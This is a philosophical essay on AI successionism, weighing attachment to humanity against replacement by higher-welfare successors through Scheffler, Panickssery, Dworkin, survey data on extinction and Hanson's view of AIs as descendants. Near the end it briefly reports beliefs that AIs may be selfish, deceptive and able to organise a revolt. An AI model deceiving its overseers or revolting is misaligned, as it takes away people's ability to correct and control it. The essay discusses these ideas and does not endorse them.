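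The same distinctions apply to the Earth. If people could dismantle it to build a planet with finer forests and oceans, its particular value would give anyone a reason to object, even an alien who had only read about it. Its personal value depends on people's connection with it, so descendants who had lived around other stars for ten thousand years might feel no attachment to it, though they could still recognise that it was worth keeping. Attachment to the Earth can also conflict with attachment to humanity. Someone who loved the planet more than humanity might rather leave it to Panickssery's llamas than let humans strip it for raw materials.

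If humanity has particular value, a benevolent alien has a reason to regret its end, just as a human does. In the original choice between Home and Successor, this reason favours only humanity, because the successors do not exist yet. But once a successor civilisation exists, it has particular value too, and humans have a reason to preserve it. Particular value therefore can't justify siding with humans against an equally valuable existing civilisation. The loyalty that Williams defended depends on humanity being ours, so it requires personal value.

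### Whether humanity's survival matters in itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for preventing extinction. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable as an end and not just as a means, and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. Frick compares humanity in this respect to the wonders of nature.

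These reasons have different implications for population size. If we should maximise the number of happy lives, 20 billion descendants at 50 are better than 10 billion at 50, but if we should sustain humanity, either population is enough. A person can therefore think extinction would be terrible without thinking that there should be more people. She can also prefer Home to Successor without believing that any individual human matters more than any individual successor.

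However, it isn't clear what sustaining humanity involves. According to *‘Humanity’*, Frick asks what the survival of humanity means but gives no positive answer. The same paper suggests that most people think of humanity as something like a corporate body, independent of its members, rather than simply as all the humans alive at a given time. If so, keeping a few thousand humans alive in a reserve while successors ran everything else might not sustain what people care about.

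Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that the timing of extinction does not matter from an impersonal perspective, but that people can still reasonably want humanity to continue for local and personal reasons. They want successors who will think about them and their work, much as parents want children to whom they can leave something they value. This wish can be a central part of a good life, and it does not require a grand story about the purpose of human existence. But Lenman thinks it should give way when those successors would suffer greatly, and he considers it pathological to have children no matter how badly their lives will go.

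Suppose humanity could end in the year 3000 or in the year 300,000, with people living well until then. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare impartially and thinks extra happy lives make the world better would much prefer the later date. Lenman thinks the later date is not impersonally better, although people alive in the year 3000 would have good reasons of their own to want another generation. If each generation wanted a next one, humanity might last a very long time without anyone caring about the distant future. Lenman's reasons apply best to the next few generations, because few people can expect anyone to remember them or continue their work a million years from now. Most people would need a different reason to care whether there will be humans then.

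### Whether Scheffler gives reasons or describes feelings

Greaves objects that Scheffler describes how people feel without showing that they should feel that way. On the utilitarian account, the welfare of future people matters from an impartial point of view, so it should also matter to us. Scheffler points out that future generations already matter to us. If someone asks why she should worry about them, Scheffler's answer is that many people love humanity and would be distressed by its end. She may then ask why she should love humanity, which Greaves thinks is not very different from her first question.

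Greaves also doubts that the reasons of interest stand on their own. If they are self-interested, she thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give them much attention. She estimates, fairly conservatively in her view, that 10¹⁶ people may live in the future, and says their lives surely matter more than whether someone feels better about her own life as she hangs out the laundry. Scheffler rejects the self-interested reading, saying that we have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that, in that case, reasons of interest add nothing to love and valuation. If future generations simply matter, these reasons add nothing to the utilitarian account either. She suspects that people love humanity because they recognise that future generations matter, in which case Scheffler has not found an alternative to utilitarianism.

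On Scheffler's account, to value something is partly to believe that it is valuable, and a person can be wrong about that. Nebel restates the view with an explicit condition, that we have reason to preserve what we value if it is worth valuing. Attachment to a cruel tradition would not justify keeping it. But when something is worth valuing, people who are attached to it have an additional reason to preserve it that others lack. Similarly, if a man asks why he should visit his friend in hospital instead of an equally lonely stranger, "because he is your friend" is a reason and not just a report of his feelings.

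Greaves's suspicion is plausible when the alternative to human survival is an empty universe, because love of humanity and concern for welfare then both favour survival. They favour different outcomes when humanity could have better successors. If people loved humanity only because future welfare matters, they should be willing to choose Successor once they learned that its total welfare was higher. Many would refuse, just as a father would refuse to exchange his daughter for a happier child. Scheffler's reasons therefore differ from utilitarian ones.

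Greaves could still say that those who refuse are making a mistake. Scheffler's answer has force for people who are attached to humanity and think, on reflection, that it deserves their attachment, but much less for someone who feels no such attachment and asks why she should form one.

### Status quo bias

Preferring what already exists can also look like a common error of judgement. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe an experiment in which students received either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar and could then swap it for the other. Because the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted to trade, but roughly 90% kept what they had.

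Researchers found something similar among electricity customers in California. When they offered customers with very reliable service six combinations of reliability and price, 60.2% chose the one they already had. Only 5.7% chose the cheaper and less reliable service that another group of customers was getting. In that other group, 58.3% preferred to keep the less reliable service.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad overall consequences should consider whether decreasing it would too. If she thinks it would, she should explain why the current level is better than the levels on either side. If she can't, we have reason to suspect that she is biased. Their main example is human intelligence. Most people who object to raising it would also object to lowering it, and it would be a surprising coincidence if people were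 already exactly as intelligent as they should be.

A supporter of Home can pass this test for welfare. She would be glad if her descendants' welfare rose from 50 to 60 and sorry if it fell to 40, so she does not think 50 is ideal. She objects to reaching 60 by replacing them with someone else. Replacement has no obvious opposite, so the test does not easily apply to it.

Bostrom and Ord's second test is harder for her to avoid. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply threatens to cause mild brain damage, and that people use gene therapy to offset the effect. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they ever were unless someone poisons the water again. Poisoning it would be absurd, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that enhancing intelligence would have been good even if nobody had been poisoned.

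In a similar story about Home, humans died out long ago and 20 billion successors now live at a welfare level of 60. The successors could bring about a future with 10 billion humans at level 50, but only by dying out themselves. Hardly anyone would say they should. A critic might infer that Successor is better and that people prefer Home only because they happen to start from a world with humans.

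A conservative can consistently hold that we and our successors should each keep what we have rather than exchange it for what the other has. If a woman had moved to a different town, she would have loved different friends and had no reason to swap them for the friends she actually has. It doesn't follow that she should give up her actual friends now.

This reply is consistent, but it means the conservative can't claim that Home is better for the world, because the successors would then have had a reason to restore it. The conservative can say only that people have different reasons depending on what already exists and what they are attached to. Bostrom and Ord similarly allow that students who had become fond of their mugs may not have been irrational, but they add that someone making an ethical judgement must do more than register her likings. Attachment can therefore explain why a person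 wants humanity to continue, but it is weak evidence that a human future would be the better outcome.

Scheffler doubts that there is any neutral alternative to favouring existing things, because people can become attached only to what they are acquainted with. A person might try to give up all attachments, but the argument for doing so would be an objection to attachment in general, not to a bias towards things that exist. Scheffler is probably right that this bias comes with valuing anything at all. This does not settle how much the bias should count against a large gain for others, and he accepts that strong enough reasons of other kinds can outweigh it.

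### Valuing people who do not exist yet

If attachment requires acquaintance, nobody can be attached to the 10 billion descendants in the Home future. Hiller argues that future people seem replaceable in a way that present people are not. If our actions change who will live in the future, but just as many people live just as well, we do not regard the change as a tragedy. An impartialist can ask why we should regard it as a tragedy when the people who live instead are not human.

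Scheffler accepts that our disposition to preserve things applies directly only to what exists or has existed, but he thinks concern for future people follows from it indirectly. Someone who loves her choir may want it to go on singing for another century without knowing who will be in it. She is attached to the choir, which already exists and will need new singers. Similarly, someone can be attached to humanity and so want there to be future humans, without caring which ones. Humanity continues whichever future humans are born, but not if unrelated beings replace them all.

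Nebel thinks that requiring acquaintance is too strict. People have reason to preserve distant planets and wilderness that nobody has ever seen, and many value parts of their heritage that disappeared before they were born. Scheffler might reply that we are attached to our thoughts of these things. But we can also have thoughts about things that do not exist yet, so this reply would weaken his case for favouring existing things. A person who spent years imagining a wonderful successor civilisation might become attached to that idea and then have a similar reason to bring the civilisation about.

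What people are attached to also matters. Scheffler writes that what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue". Crocker (2021) doubts that the familiar causal links between generations matter so much. He argues that we would and should care about those who come after us, for the reasons Scheffler gives, even if they were connected to us in very unfamiliar ways. If he is right, someone who mainly values music, science or friendship could be satisfied with successors who carried these on, but someone who loves human beings as such would still want some of those successors to be human.

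## Group preference as a personal preference

Scheffler thinks people who love humanity have a reason to keep it going, provided it deserves their love. Nina Panickssery makes a weaker claim in her 2025 essay against replacing humanity with AI. Successionists usually ask her why her definition of value should require "biological meat-humans". She agrees that it need not, but thinks the objection misses her point because she is expressing a preference for her own kind, not proposing a theory of value.

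She compares preferring one's own group to preferring one's family. She prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and she would not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She complains that successionists deny this preference altogether. She would understand if they said only that humanity was doomed and that it was good that other minds would carry on, but she says they tell people to choose extinction and be happy about it.

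Evidence that the successors would be better off cannot refute this position, because Panickssery can accept that the Successor future contains far more welfare and still want Home. But on this view she also has very little to say to someone who doesn't share her preference. One commenter on the essay told her she had evidently judged that she did not want to be replaced, and asked what else there was. The remaining question is how other people, including those who do not share her preference, should treat it.

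### The right to prefer one's own

Panickssery replied that she would not expect anyone else to prefer her family, but she did expect people to agree that everyone should have the right to prefer their own family and that the human species should exist.

Two parents who each want the last place at a school for their own child want incompatible things, so they can agree only on a rule about what parents may do. Humans who want their species to continue want the same thing, so they can work together without a bargain, and Panickssery hopes they will. But if conscious successors already existed, they and humans would be in the same position as the two parents. A human who claimed the right to prefer her own kind would have to grant the successors the same right.

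People do not always benefit from a right to favour their own. Suppose two parents each hold a medicine that would give their own child 5 units of welfare and the other parent's child 8. Each child gains 5 if both parents keep their medicine for their own child, and 8 if they exchange medicines. Even parents who cared only about their own children would do better under a rule that made them exchange. Derek Parfit used cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that ordinary partiality can defeat its own aims. The shared interest Panickssery describes exists when people look after their own better than outsiders would, as parents usually do. It is less certain for humanity as a whole. If machines could protect humans from extinction better than human governments could, people who wanted humanity to last might have to give up some control.

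### Whether a good world would leave room for the preference

Panickssery worries that many people who work on AI safety would welcome replacement by a sufficiently advanced AI that shared human values. A commenter replied that such an AI would replace humanity only if that were right, which seemed unlikely because making the world better means starting from the world as it is, with humans in it. Panickssery answered that she had no reason to think her wish for descendants had anything to do with what was right, so she could not rely on an AI that did the right thing to fulfil it.

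The commenter then distinguished values about how the whole world should develop from the aims of the people in it. A good world could be one in which people keep their differing preferences, quarrel and make mistakes, because people like that already exist. Panickssery would not need to prove that she was right to want human descendants, because a good world would let her pursue what she wanted.

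An impartialist could accept much of this, since people tend to be happier when they can live by their own preferences. But being free to pursue a preference does not guarantee that it will be fulfilled. Someone who wants to raise a child can do so if others leave her alone, but someone who wants there to be humans in a thousand years also needs other people to want children. Suppose that in each generation nine-tenths of people freely choose to have artificial offspring instead, while the rest have just enough children to replace themselves. After ten generations, a human population of 8 billion would have shrunk to less than one person, even though nobody had interfered with anyone's choice.

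The permission might not last either. Another commenter thought that most humans, after reflection, might endorse some form of successionism and regard having an unenhanced child as child abuse, because such a child would be more likely to suffer. A participant agreed that an AI aligned with human values could be a serious threat to anyone whose values were unusual by the standards of whoever aligned it. Someone else suggested that an AI could follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Someone replied that the result might depend on who had influence over opinion before the process began. A person with Panickssery's preference therefore has reason to care both who holds power and whether they mean well.

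### Hardwired drives

Panickssery says that biology has hardwired her preference for her own kind. One commenter replied that biology had also given them a preference for defeating and hurting opponents, and that they worked hard to sideline it, which shows that people can have a drive without endorsing it.

This objection differs from Singer and de Lazari-Radek's evolutionary argument against the belief in loyalty to kin. Their argument does not work against a bare preference, because a preference is not true or false. If Panickssery learned that natural selection had caused her to prefer her family, that would not show she had been mistaken about anything.

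The commenter's point is about whether people endorse their own group preference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict, for example, craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. To show that a group preference is like that craving, a critic has to show that the person would rather not have it. Learning where the preference came from might make some people want to be rid of it, but others might keep it willingly, as a father who reads about kin selection seldom loves his daughter any less.

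Another participant called the comparison with aggression misleading because some inherited drives undermine a person's other aims, while others can be kept without sacrificing anything else. The first commenter replied that a preference for humans did conflict with other aims, such as promoting happiness in every kind of being and a diversity of minds. Anyone who filled the world with humans and left no room for conscious AIs would be giving up some of both. The commenter is right about this where resources are limited, as they are in the choice between Home and Successor. But the conflict doesn't show which aim should take priority, and a person who values both human continuity and happiness in general could favor either after careful thought.

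Panickssery may also be wrong about the source of her preference. As discussed earlier, selection explains attachment to relatives and small groups much better than it explains wanting humans to exist in a million years. If she learned the wider preference from her culture, or extended it by analogy from her family, she has more room to reconsider it than "hardwired" implies. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* traces the successionists' own view to a need for relief from distress. An unflattering origin gives people on either side a reason to reconsider their preferences, but they may still decide to keep them.

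One commenter went to the opposite extreme and tried to derive ethics from evolution. The commenter argued that people's moral sense evolved to apply to members of their own coalition, and that something that did not evolve has no moral claims of its own, so a world containing only AIs would be worthless. Selection can explain why people care about some beings and ignore others, but that does not mean the beings they ignore do not matter. By the commenter's reasoning, someone whose moral sense had evolved to cover only her tribe would have had no reason to extend it to outsiders.

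### "My values" and "our values"

Panickssery usually speaks of her own kind, but people who share her view often speak of protecting human values, which is a different goal. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) questions the usual assumption that preventing human disempowerment should come first. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, Barnett adds that he vehemently disagrees with the values of many humans but still respects their autonomy and would not take away their legal rights. He would treat AIs with values he disliked the same way, and he considers it largely arbitrary, from an impartial moral perspective, to privilege "human values" over "AI values".

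The charge of arbitrariness does not apply to Panickssery's position, because she does not argue from an impartial perspective. But the observation about other humans is still a problem for her. If she wants a future shaped by her values, a human future may disappoint her, because most humans might come to forbid the unenhanced children she wants people to be free to have. If she wants humans to exist whatever they value, she has to accept even a future run by humans she would find repellent. A person can hold both preferences, but only the second is a preference for humanity.

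*Cosmopolitan values don't come free* gives a reason to think that "our values" still means something. It distinguishes narrow human desires, such as wanting vanilla ice cream, from broad ones, such as wanting everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and aliens to have whatever satisfies them. Even the broad desires are human, and other minds need not find them compelling. All the futures humans want fall within a narrow range of those that minds could want, so two people who disagree bitterly about politics may still have similar values compared with a mind that has no interest in anyone's satisfaction.

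That only partly weakens Barnett's observation. Whether an AI trained on human writing would fall inside the band is an empirical question, and Barnett expects such AIs to be fairly close to us. If he is right, someone who wants her own values to prevail might sometimes do better to back an AI than another human, though this would not appeal to someone who wants humans to continue.

### Ethical and subjective preferences

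Harsanyi distinguished between subjective and ethical preferences, which allows one person to hold both of the attitudes that divide Panickssery from her critics. A person's subjective preferences are what she actually prefers, for any reason, including self-interest, affection and taste. Her ethical preferences are the ones she would form in the position of the impartial observer described earlier.

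A woman might want Home because she loves humanity and also judge, from the observer's position, that Successor is better. These views are consistent, because the first is about what she wants and the second is about what she would choose from behind a veil that hid her identity. Panickssery's concession about value and her preference for her own kind fit this pattern well. Harsanyi's distinction does not determine which preference a person should act on when the two conflict. He treated ethical preferences as the ones that express a moral judgement, but a person may ask how far such judgements should govern her life.

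Other people's subjective preferences help determine the observer's ethical ones, because she takes on the tastes of each person she might be. Harsanyi held that what is good for a person depends ultimately on what that person wants. Panickssery could therefore argue that even if her preference is no guide to what is best overall, satisfying it might be part of what is best overall, as satisfying a preference for vanilla is. One commenter argued this way on her behalf, defending a form of utilitarianism that counts the wishes of people who now exist. The commenter believed that most of them do not want AI to replace humanity.

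### Preferences about other people's fates

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) whether such wishes belong in the total. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone will have or do herself, from external preferences, which concern what other people will have or do. His sense of "personal" is narrower than the one used in the rest of this discussion. It covers Panickssery's wish to have human children, but her wish that there should be humans long after her death is external.

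Suppose a village of ten people must give a vacant farm to one of its members, Ines or Tomas. Ines comes from an old local family, and Tomas arrived recently. Ines would gain 20 units from having the farm, while Tomas, who is poorer, would gain 30. Of the other eight villagers, six want a local family to have the farm, and satisfying this wish counts as 3 units for each of them. The other two do not mind who gets it.

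| Whose preference | If Ines gets the farm | If Tomas gets the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, for herself | 20 | 0 |
| Tomas, for himself | 0 | 30 |
| Six villagers, for a local family | 18 | 0 |
| Two villagers with no preference | 0 | 0 |
| Total with personal preferences only | 20 | 30 |
| Total with external preferences included | 38 | 30 |

Tomas should get the farm if only personal preferences count, and Ines should if external preferences count as well. Dworkin objected that including external preferences counts some people twice. Ines benefits from her own preference and again from the preferences of people who favour her, so her total is 38 units instead of 20. Tomas would gain more from the farm, but he loses it because he has fewer friends.

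Dworkin later argued this using the example of a community in which many people want a woman called Sarah to count twice as much as anyone else. A theory that adds up everyone's preferences equally cannot fully satisfy this wish without abandoning that equality. A preference that human descendants should count for more than unrelated successors has much the same structure. An impartialist who includes it in her total brings back the unequal weights she had excluded on principle, now because people want them.

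Large numbers make the problem worse. Suppose 8 billion people each had a faint preference against the existence of some group of successors, and satisfying it would add 0.0015 units to each person's welfare. The total would be 12 million units, which equals the entire welfare of 200,000 successors with 60 units each. Few people would think that a mild distaste among strangers who would never meet these successors could outweigh so many good lives.

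In the 1970s Harsanyi excluded only antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice. Wanting humans to continue is not malicious, so it would have passed this test. By 1988 he had accepted excluding external preferences in general, including kind ones, partly because people with many well-wishers would otherwise count for more than people with few.

Another reason for excluding them concerns what makes a life go well. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, feeling sympathy and wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. Parfit's desire has been satisfied, but it is hard to believe that his own life has gone any better. The same seems true of a person who idly hopes there will be humans in the year 300,000.

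Other theorists count at least some external preferences. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1979), in *Between Utility and Rights*, denied that Dworkin had found any double counting. In the village, each of the six neighbours has one preference, and the total includes it once. Leaving it out would treat them as if they did not care about something they do care about. Hart seems right about the arithmetic. If giving Ines the farm is wrong, it is because the neighbours' wishes are the wrong sort of thing to decide who gets it, and that needs a separate argument.

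Excluding all external preferences also goes further than many people would accept. A mother's wish that her daughter recover from an illness, for the daughter's sake, is external in Dworkin's sense, yet the mother's life goes badly if the daughter dies. Parfit considered a narrower view on which only desires about one's own life affect how well it goes. On that view, a parent's success in raising her children can count, because raising them is something she did. A person who spent forty years working to prevent human extinction might similarly have a stake in whether she succeeded. Someone who merely prefers Home when asked would have a much smaller stake.

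Even counting every external preference might not favour Home. Suppose that everyone wants their own kind to exist, and that satisfying this wish is worth *x* units to each person or successor. This adds 18*x* billion units to Home, for 8 billion people now alive and 10 billion descendants, and 20*x* billion to Successor, for 20 billion successors. So counting everyone's group preference equally slightly increases Successor's lead. Home benefits only if the wishes of people now alive count and those of later beings do not, or if people now alive have much stronger preferences. One commenter defended the first option by saying that successors who never exist have no wishes to frustrate, but this is a claim about population ethics and needs its own defence.

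### What people think about extinction

Panickssery thinks most people share her preference for having descendants, and another participant thought a majority would, highly likely, not want AI to replace humanity. Neither offered survey evidence. Psychologists have studied the related question of how bad people think human extinction would be, and their results support a widespread group preference less clearly than one might expect.

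Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants were then asked whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Choosing the second implies that extinction is uniquely bad, because it means judging the last fifth of the deaths to be worse than the first four-fifths.

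The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophes kill people | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophes kill zebras | 44% | 35% |
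| The catastrophes make people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| The catastrophes kill people, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| The catastrophes kill people, and any survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras than when they were human. Schubert and colleagues had predicted this because they thought that people feel strongly for human victims, focus on their deaths, and give less weight to the loss of the species. The deaths of zebras would seem less terrible, so the loss of the species would stand out more.

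People who find zebra extinction uniquely bad, but not human extinction, do not necessarily care more about the survival of zebras than about that of their own species. Suppose someone assigns a loss of 100 to the deaths of 80% of humans and a loss of 150 to human extinction. Going from the first catastrophe to the second adds 50, which is less than the initial loss of 100, so she does not find human extinction uniquely bad. If she assigns losses of 1 and 3 to the same catastrophes for zebras, the second step adds 2, which is more than the initial loss of 1, so she does find zebra extinction uniquely bad. Yet she rates the final step to extinction as 25 times worse for humans than for zebras.

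The zebra result shows that people can care about the survival of another species. That concern looks more like the value Cohen saw in existing things than like loyalty to one's own kind. If people object to losing any species, part of their objection to human extinction may have nothing to do with being human.

The sterilisation version is closest to the peaceful replacement that Shiller proposes, because nobody dies early. It doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, but the increase among Americans was not statistically significant. In every version, however, extinction leaves nobody to take humanity's place. The happy-future version raised the share most, but it changed both the amount of future welfare and whether humans would be there to enjoy it, so a participant who cared only about total welfare could have given the same answer as one who cared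 only about humanity.

People who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause answered very differently. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. The whole group had only 71 members, recruited through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and related social media groups. Many effective altruists profess impartiality, so loyalty to their species is unlikely to be their main motive, but the study did not separate their motives.

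More recent surveys confirm that most people think human extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024 whether extinction within the next century would be good or bad. In each group, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, between 6.5% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The results were similar in the two countries, although the samples were small and came from online panels.

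People's reasons for thinking extinction bad matter more here. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were that it would destroy all human progress, breach a duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to those who died. Successors who preserved human knowledge might address the first concern, and a painless transition would address the third. Most participants imagined a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone alive, though on average they still tended to think painless extinction was bad. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how they would view a gradual replacement that people agreed to.

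The strength of the concern also depended on how the researchers asked about it. In the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked the second American sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Many people want humanity to continue, but when they have to choose, they seem to give this less weight than more immediate concerns such as healthcare.

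Distance in time may weaken the concern further. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (2024), Matthew Coleman and David DeSteno found that people reported less empathy for someone suffering in the future than for someone suffering now, even though they believed both suffered equally. If empathy fades with time, the attachment that Panickssery compares to family love may be strongest towards the next few generations, and a wish for humanity to last a million years would have to rest on something less emotional.

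People also have impartial intuitions. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) examined how people compare populations of different sizes and levels of happiness. Participants thought it good to create new happy people, and they preferred populations with higher total welfare as well as those with higher average welfare. Their preference for the greater total grew stronger when they were prompted to reflect. Ordinary opinion therefore gives some support to both considerations that conflict in the choice between Home and Successor.

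### What popularity can justify

A survey that offered people Home and Successor directly would have to rule out some other explanations for their answers. Someone who thinks machines cannot feel anything, for example, may reject a machine civilisation for impartial reasons. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI could be conscious even in principle. The median estimate of that possibility in his survey of 67 experts was 90%. To detect a group preference, researchers would need to describe successors who are certainly conscious and live well, and vary only whether they descend from humans. They would also need to ask separately which future is better and which one people want, since the same person may answer differently.

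If most people wanted Home under those conditions, that would not show that Home is the better outcome, since majorities in many places have preferred their own race to others. It also would not show that the minority should change its mind. Panickssery would agree, because she does not think anyone is obliged to share her preference. She can also hold that preference without majority support.

A majority preference would matter for what governments and companies may do. Replacing humanity would use resources that belong to everyone and close off options for everyone, so people who object have a claim to be heard, whether or not a theorist includes their external preferences in a total. Shiller accepts something close to this when he says his argument does not justify forcing extinction on people who object. A majority may decline to create successors, but a vote among humans could not entitle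 them to destroy conscious successors who already existed and had no vote.

Majority opinion can also change. The share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 77% when the researchers added a few sentences about a happy future, so opinions on these questions are probably not settled. If people came to know and like artificial minds, a majority might one day prefer Successor. Anyone who had defended Home because most people wanted it would then lose that argument, but Panickssery could still oppose replacement for the reason she gave at the start.

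## What makes successors one's own

It is unclear who would count as Panickssery's own kind in a million years. Ancestry and culture usually go together now, but they may not by then. She might also care about something else, such as shared values or minds that work much like hers. Or she might accept whatever humans become, as long as they change in small steps and approve of each one.

Four imaginary futures help to separate these relations. In the first, humans' biological descendants enjoy cruelty and have forgotten everything people care about today. In the second, people upload themselves, so that computers do the work of their brains and preserve their memories and characters after their bodies die. In the third, engineers build conscious machines and raise them in human culture, and the machines still read human books after the last human has died. In the fourth, kind and honest aliens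 who have never heard of humans settle the galaxy in our place.

| Relation | Cruel descendants | Uploaded humans | Machines raised in human culture | Friendly aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological descent | Yes | Only through the people they continue | No | No |
| Shared values | No | Yes, at first | If their upbringing works | In part |
| Gradual endorsed change | Only if each generation approved of the next | If people could reflect on each step | No, unless humans turn into them by stages | No |
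| Cultural inheritance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similarity of mind | Perhaps | Yes, if uploads are conscious | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Uploaded humans do well on most of these criteria, while friendly aliens do badly. The hardest comparison is between the cruel descendants, who share little with us except ancestry, and the machines, which may share a good deal with us despite having no common ancestry.

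### Descent

Someone who cares only about descent should prefer cruel descendants to kind aliens. Parents often go on loving a child who has done terrible things, so a person can love her descendants without admiring them. But these descendants do not exist yet, and a couple who knew that any child they had would grow up to torture people would have a strong reason not to have one. Descent also does not seem necessary for successors to be one's own, since adoptive parents regard their children as fully their own. It may still matter alongside other ties.

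The economist Robin Hanson tries to extend descent to machines. His Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) urges people to free their "artificial descendants" to choose what they will become. A blog post, *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), quotes his main argument that human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants" rather than competing aliens, and that natural selection favours instincts to side with one's descendants, however strange they are. The post accuses him of missing a basic distinction.

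Hanson seems to use "descendant" in two senses. Natural selection shaped parental instincts because children carry their parents' genes. An AI may descend from humans roughly as Italian descends from Latin, but it carries no genes, so selection on genes would not favour an instinct to side with it. Hanson could still be right that people should regard AIs as their children, but he would need a different reason.

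### Gradual change

Panickssery requires more than descent. In *why i am not a successionist*, she accepts an extremely gradual improvement of humanity in which each generation comes from the one before, people endorse the change, and no one is replaced at a particular instant. She compares this to chimps evolving into humans and contrasts it with her story in which llamas take over from the chimps who farmed them.

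The two stories differ in several ways. The llamas are not the chimps' offspring, and they sterilise the chimps to get rid of them. Even without the sterilisation, Panickssery could still call the result a replacement. But no chimp endorsed the arrival of humans either. If evolution from chimps is acceptable, descent by small steps seems to be enough, and endorsement is an extra safeguard for creatures capable of it.

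Approval of each step also does not guarantee approval of the result. Suppose each generation accepts children whose values differ from its own by 2 points on some scale, but would be horrified by a difference of 20. If values shift by 2 points in the same direction every time, the eleventh generation of descendants will be 22 points away from the original people, even though no parents disapproved of their children. Panickssery's condition would then admit even the cruel descendants, as long as the cruelty developed slowly. To exclude them, she would have to require each generation to consider where the changes were leading.

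She comes closer to this when she asks whether she would support editing herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant. She is uncertain, but thinks she might if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it.

Panickssery is also willing to consider descendants who live in a computer simulation. Some people told her that if she accepts chimps evolving into humans, she should accept an accurate, very fast simulation of the same kind of process. A computer would run the lives of her uploaded family and their descendants, and the latest generation would then leave the simulation and repopulate the world. She says this might be fine if the simulation had no bugs and the uploads really were her family. But the computer would have to simulate every intermediate life in full, because she values her children whether or not they produce grandchildren.

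So biology is not essential to her view, although she thinks the ordinary biological process is reliable enough that trying to speed it up would be too risky. She seems to want a chain of lives, each worth having for its own sake. That may be why she is unsure about editing, which would produce the remote descendant without the generations in between.

Machines could satisfy her condition if humans became machines by stages. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, doubts this will happen by default. He argues that people have never merged with their swords, guns or cars, and that merging with an AI would mean rewiring the brain so thoroughly that it might no longer be the same person's brain. He also expects the combination to become worse than an AI alone. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs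 could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. If Alexander is right, most machine successors would resemble Panickssery's llamas more than her great-grandchildren.

A commenter on her essay put less weight on how successors arise, and would want to meet them first and feel the joy that comes from watching a young human play and learn. People love children and animals unrelated to them, so machines or aliens could pass this test. However, a company could design a machine to be lovable without giving it any feelings, so the joy would be poor evidence of what the successors were like.

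### Hanson's charge of partiality

Hanson also argues that people who fear AIs more than future humans are showing in-group partiality. He recorded conversations about AI risk with many people who disagreed with him, and his best single explanation for the disagreement, given in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, is that some people "other" AIs more, treating them as an out-group.

Hanson reports that people who feel partial to humans tend to expect human values to change slowly, within limits set by some human core, and mostly in response to good reasons. They also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at organising a revolt, and to value AI experiences less. Hanson thinks it would be puzzling for people to hold these beliefs together unless partiality explained them.

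That is weak evidence, because most of these beliefs are reasons to worry about AI. People who worry would tend to hold several of them even if nobody cared about species, and Hanson accepts that causation can run both ways. One of his readers suggested another explanation, that the two sides disagree about whether AIs will have values at all. If automated factories kept building self-driving cars after humans were gone, there would be nobody in that future to be prejudiced against, so a person could mourn it without prejudice.

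Hanson's argument from value drift, the change in what people value over generations, is stronger. Human values have changed enormously across history, and he thinks reason has influenced them only modestly. Even without AI, he expects values to change faster and later generations to push earlier ones out of power, perhaps violently. He expects early AIs to share many human values because companies will build them to fill human roles. While AIs remain a minority of the economy, their values should drift along with ours, and they will keep drifting afterward. He therefore asks why we should worry more about AI descendants than about biological ones.

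He compares making new kinds of minds to settling the solar system. The settlers' descendants would come to differ from people on Earth, but he sees no good reason to favour the ones who stayed behind. He likewise sees no good reason to favour biological minds over artificial ones.

The charge does not trouble Panickssery, but it matters to people who say they fear AIs only because AIs will have different values. If human descendants will also have very different values, those people need another reason to prefer human descendants to AIs.

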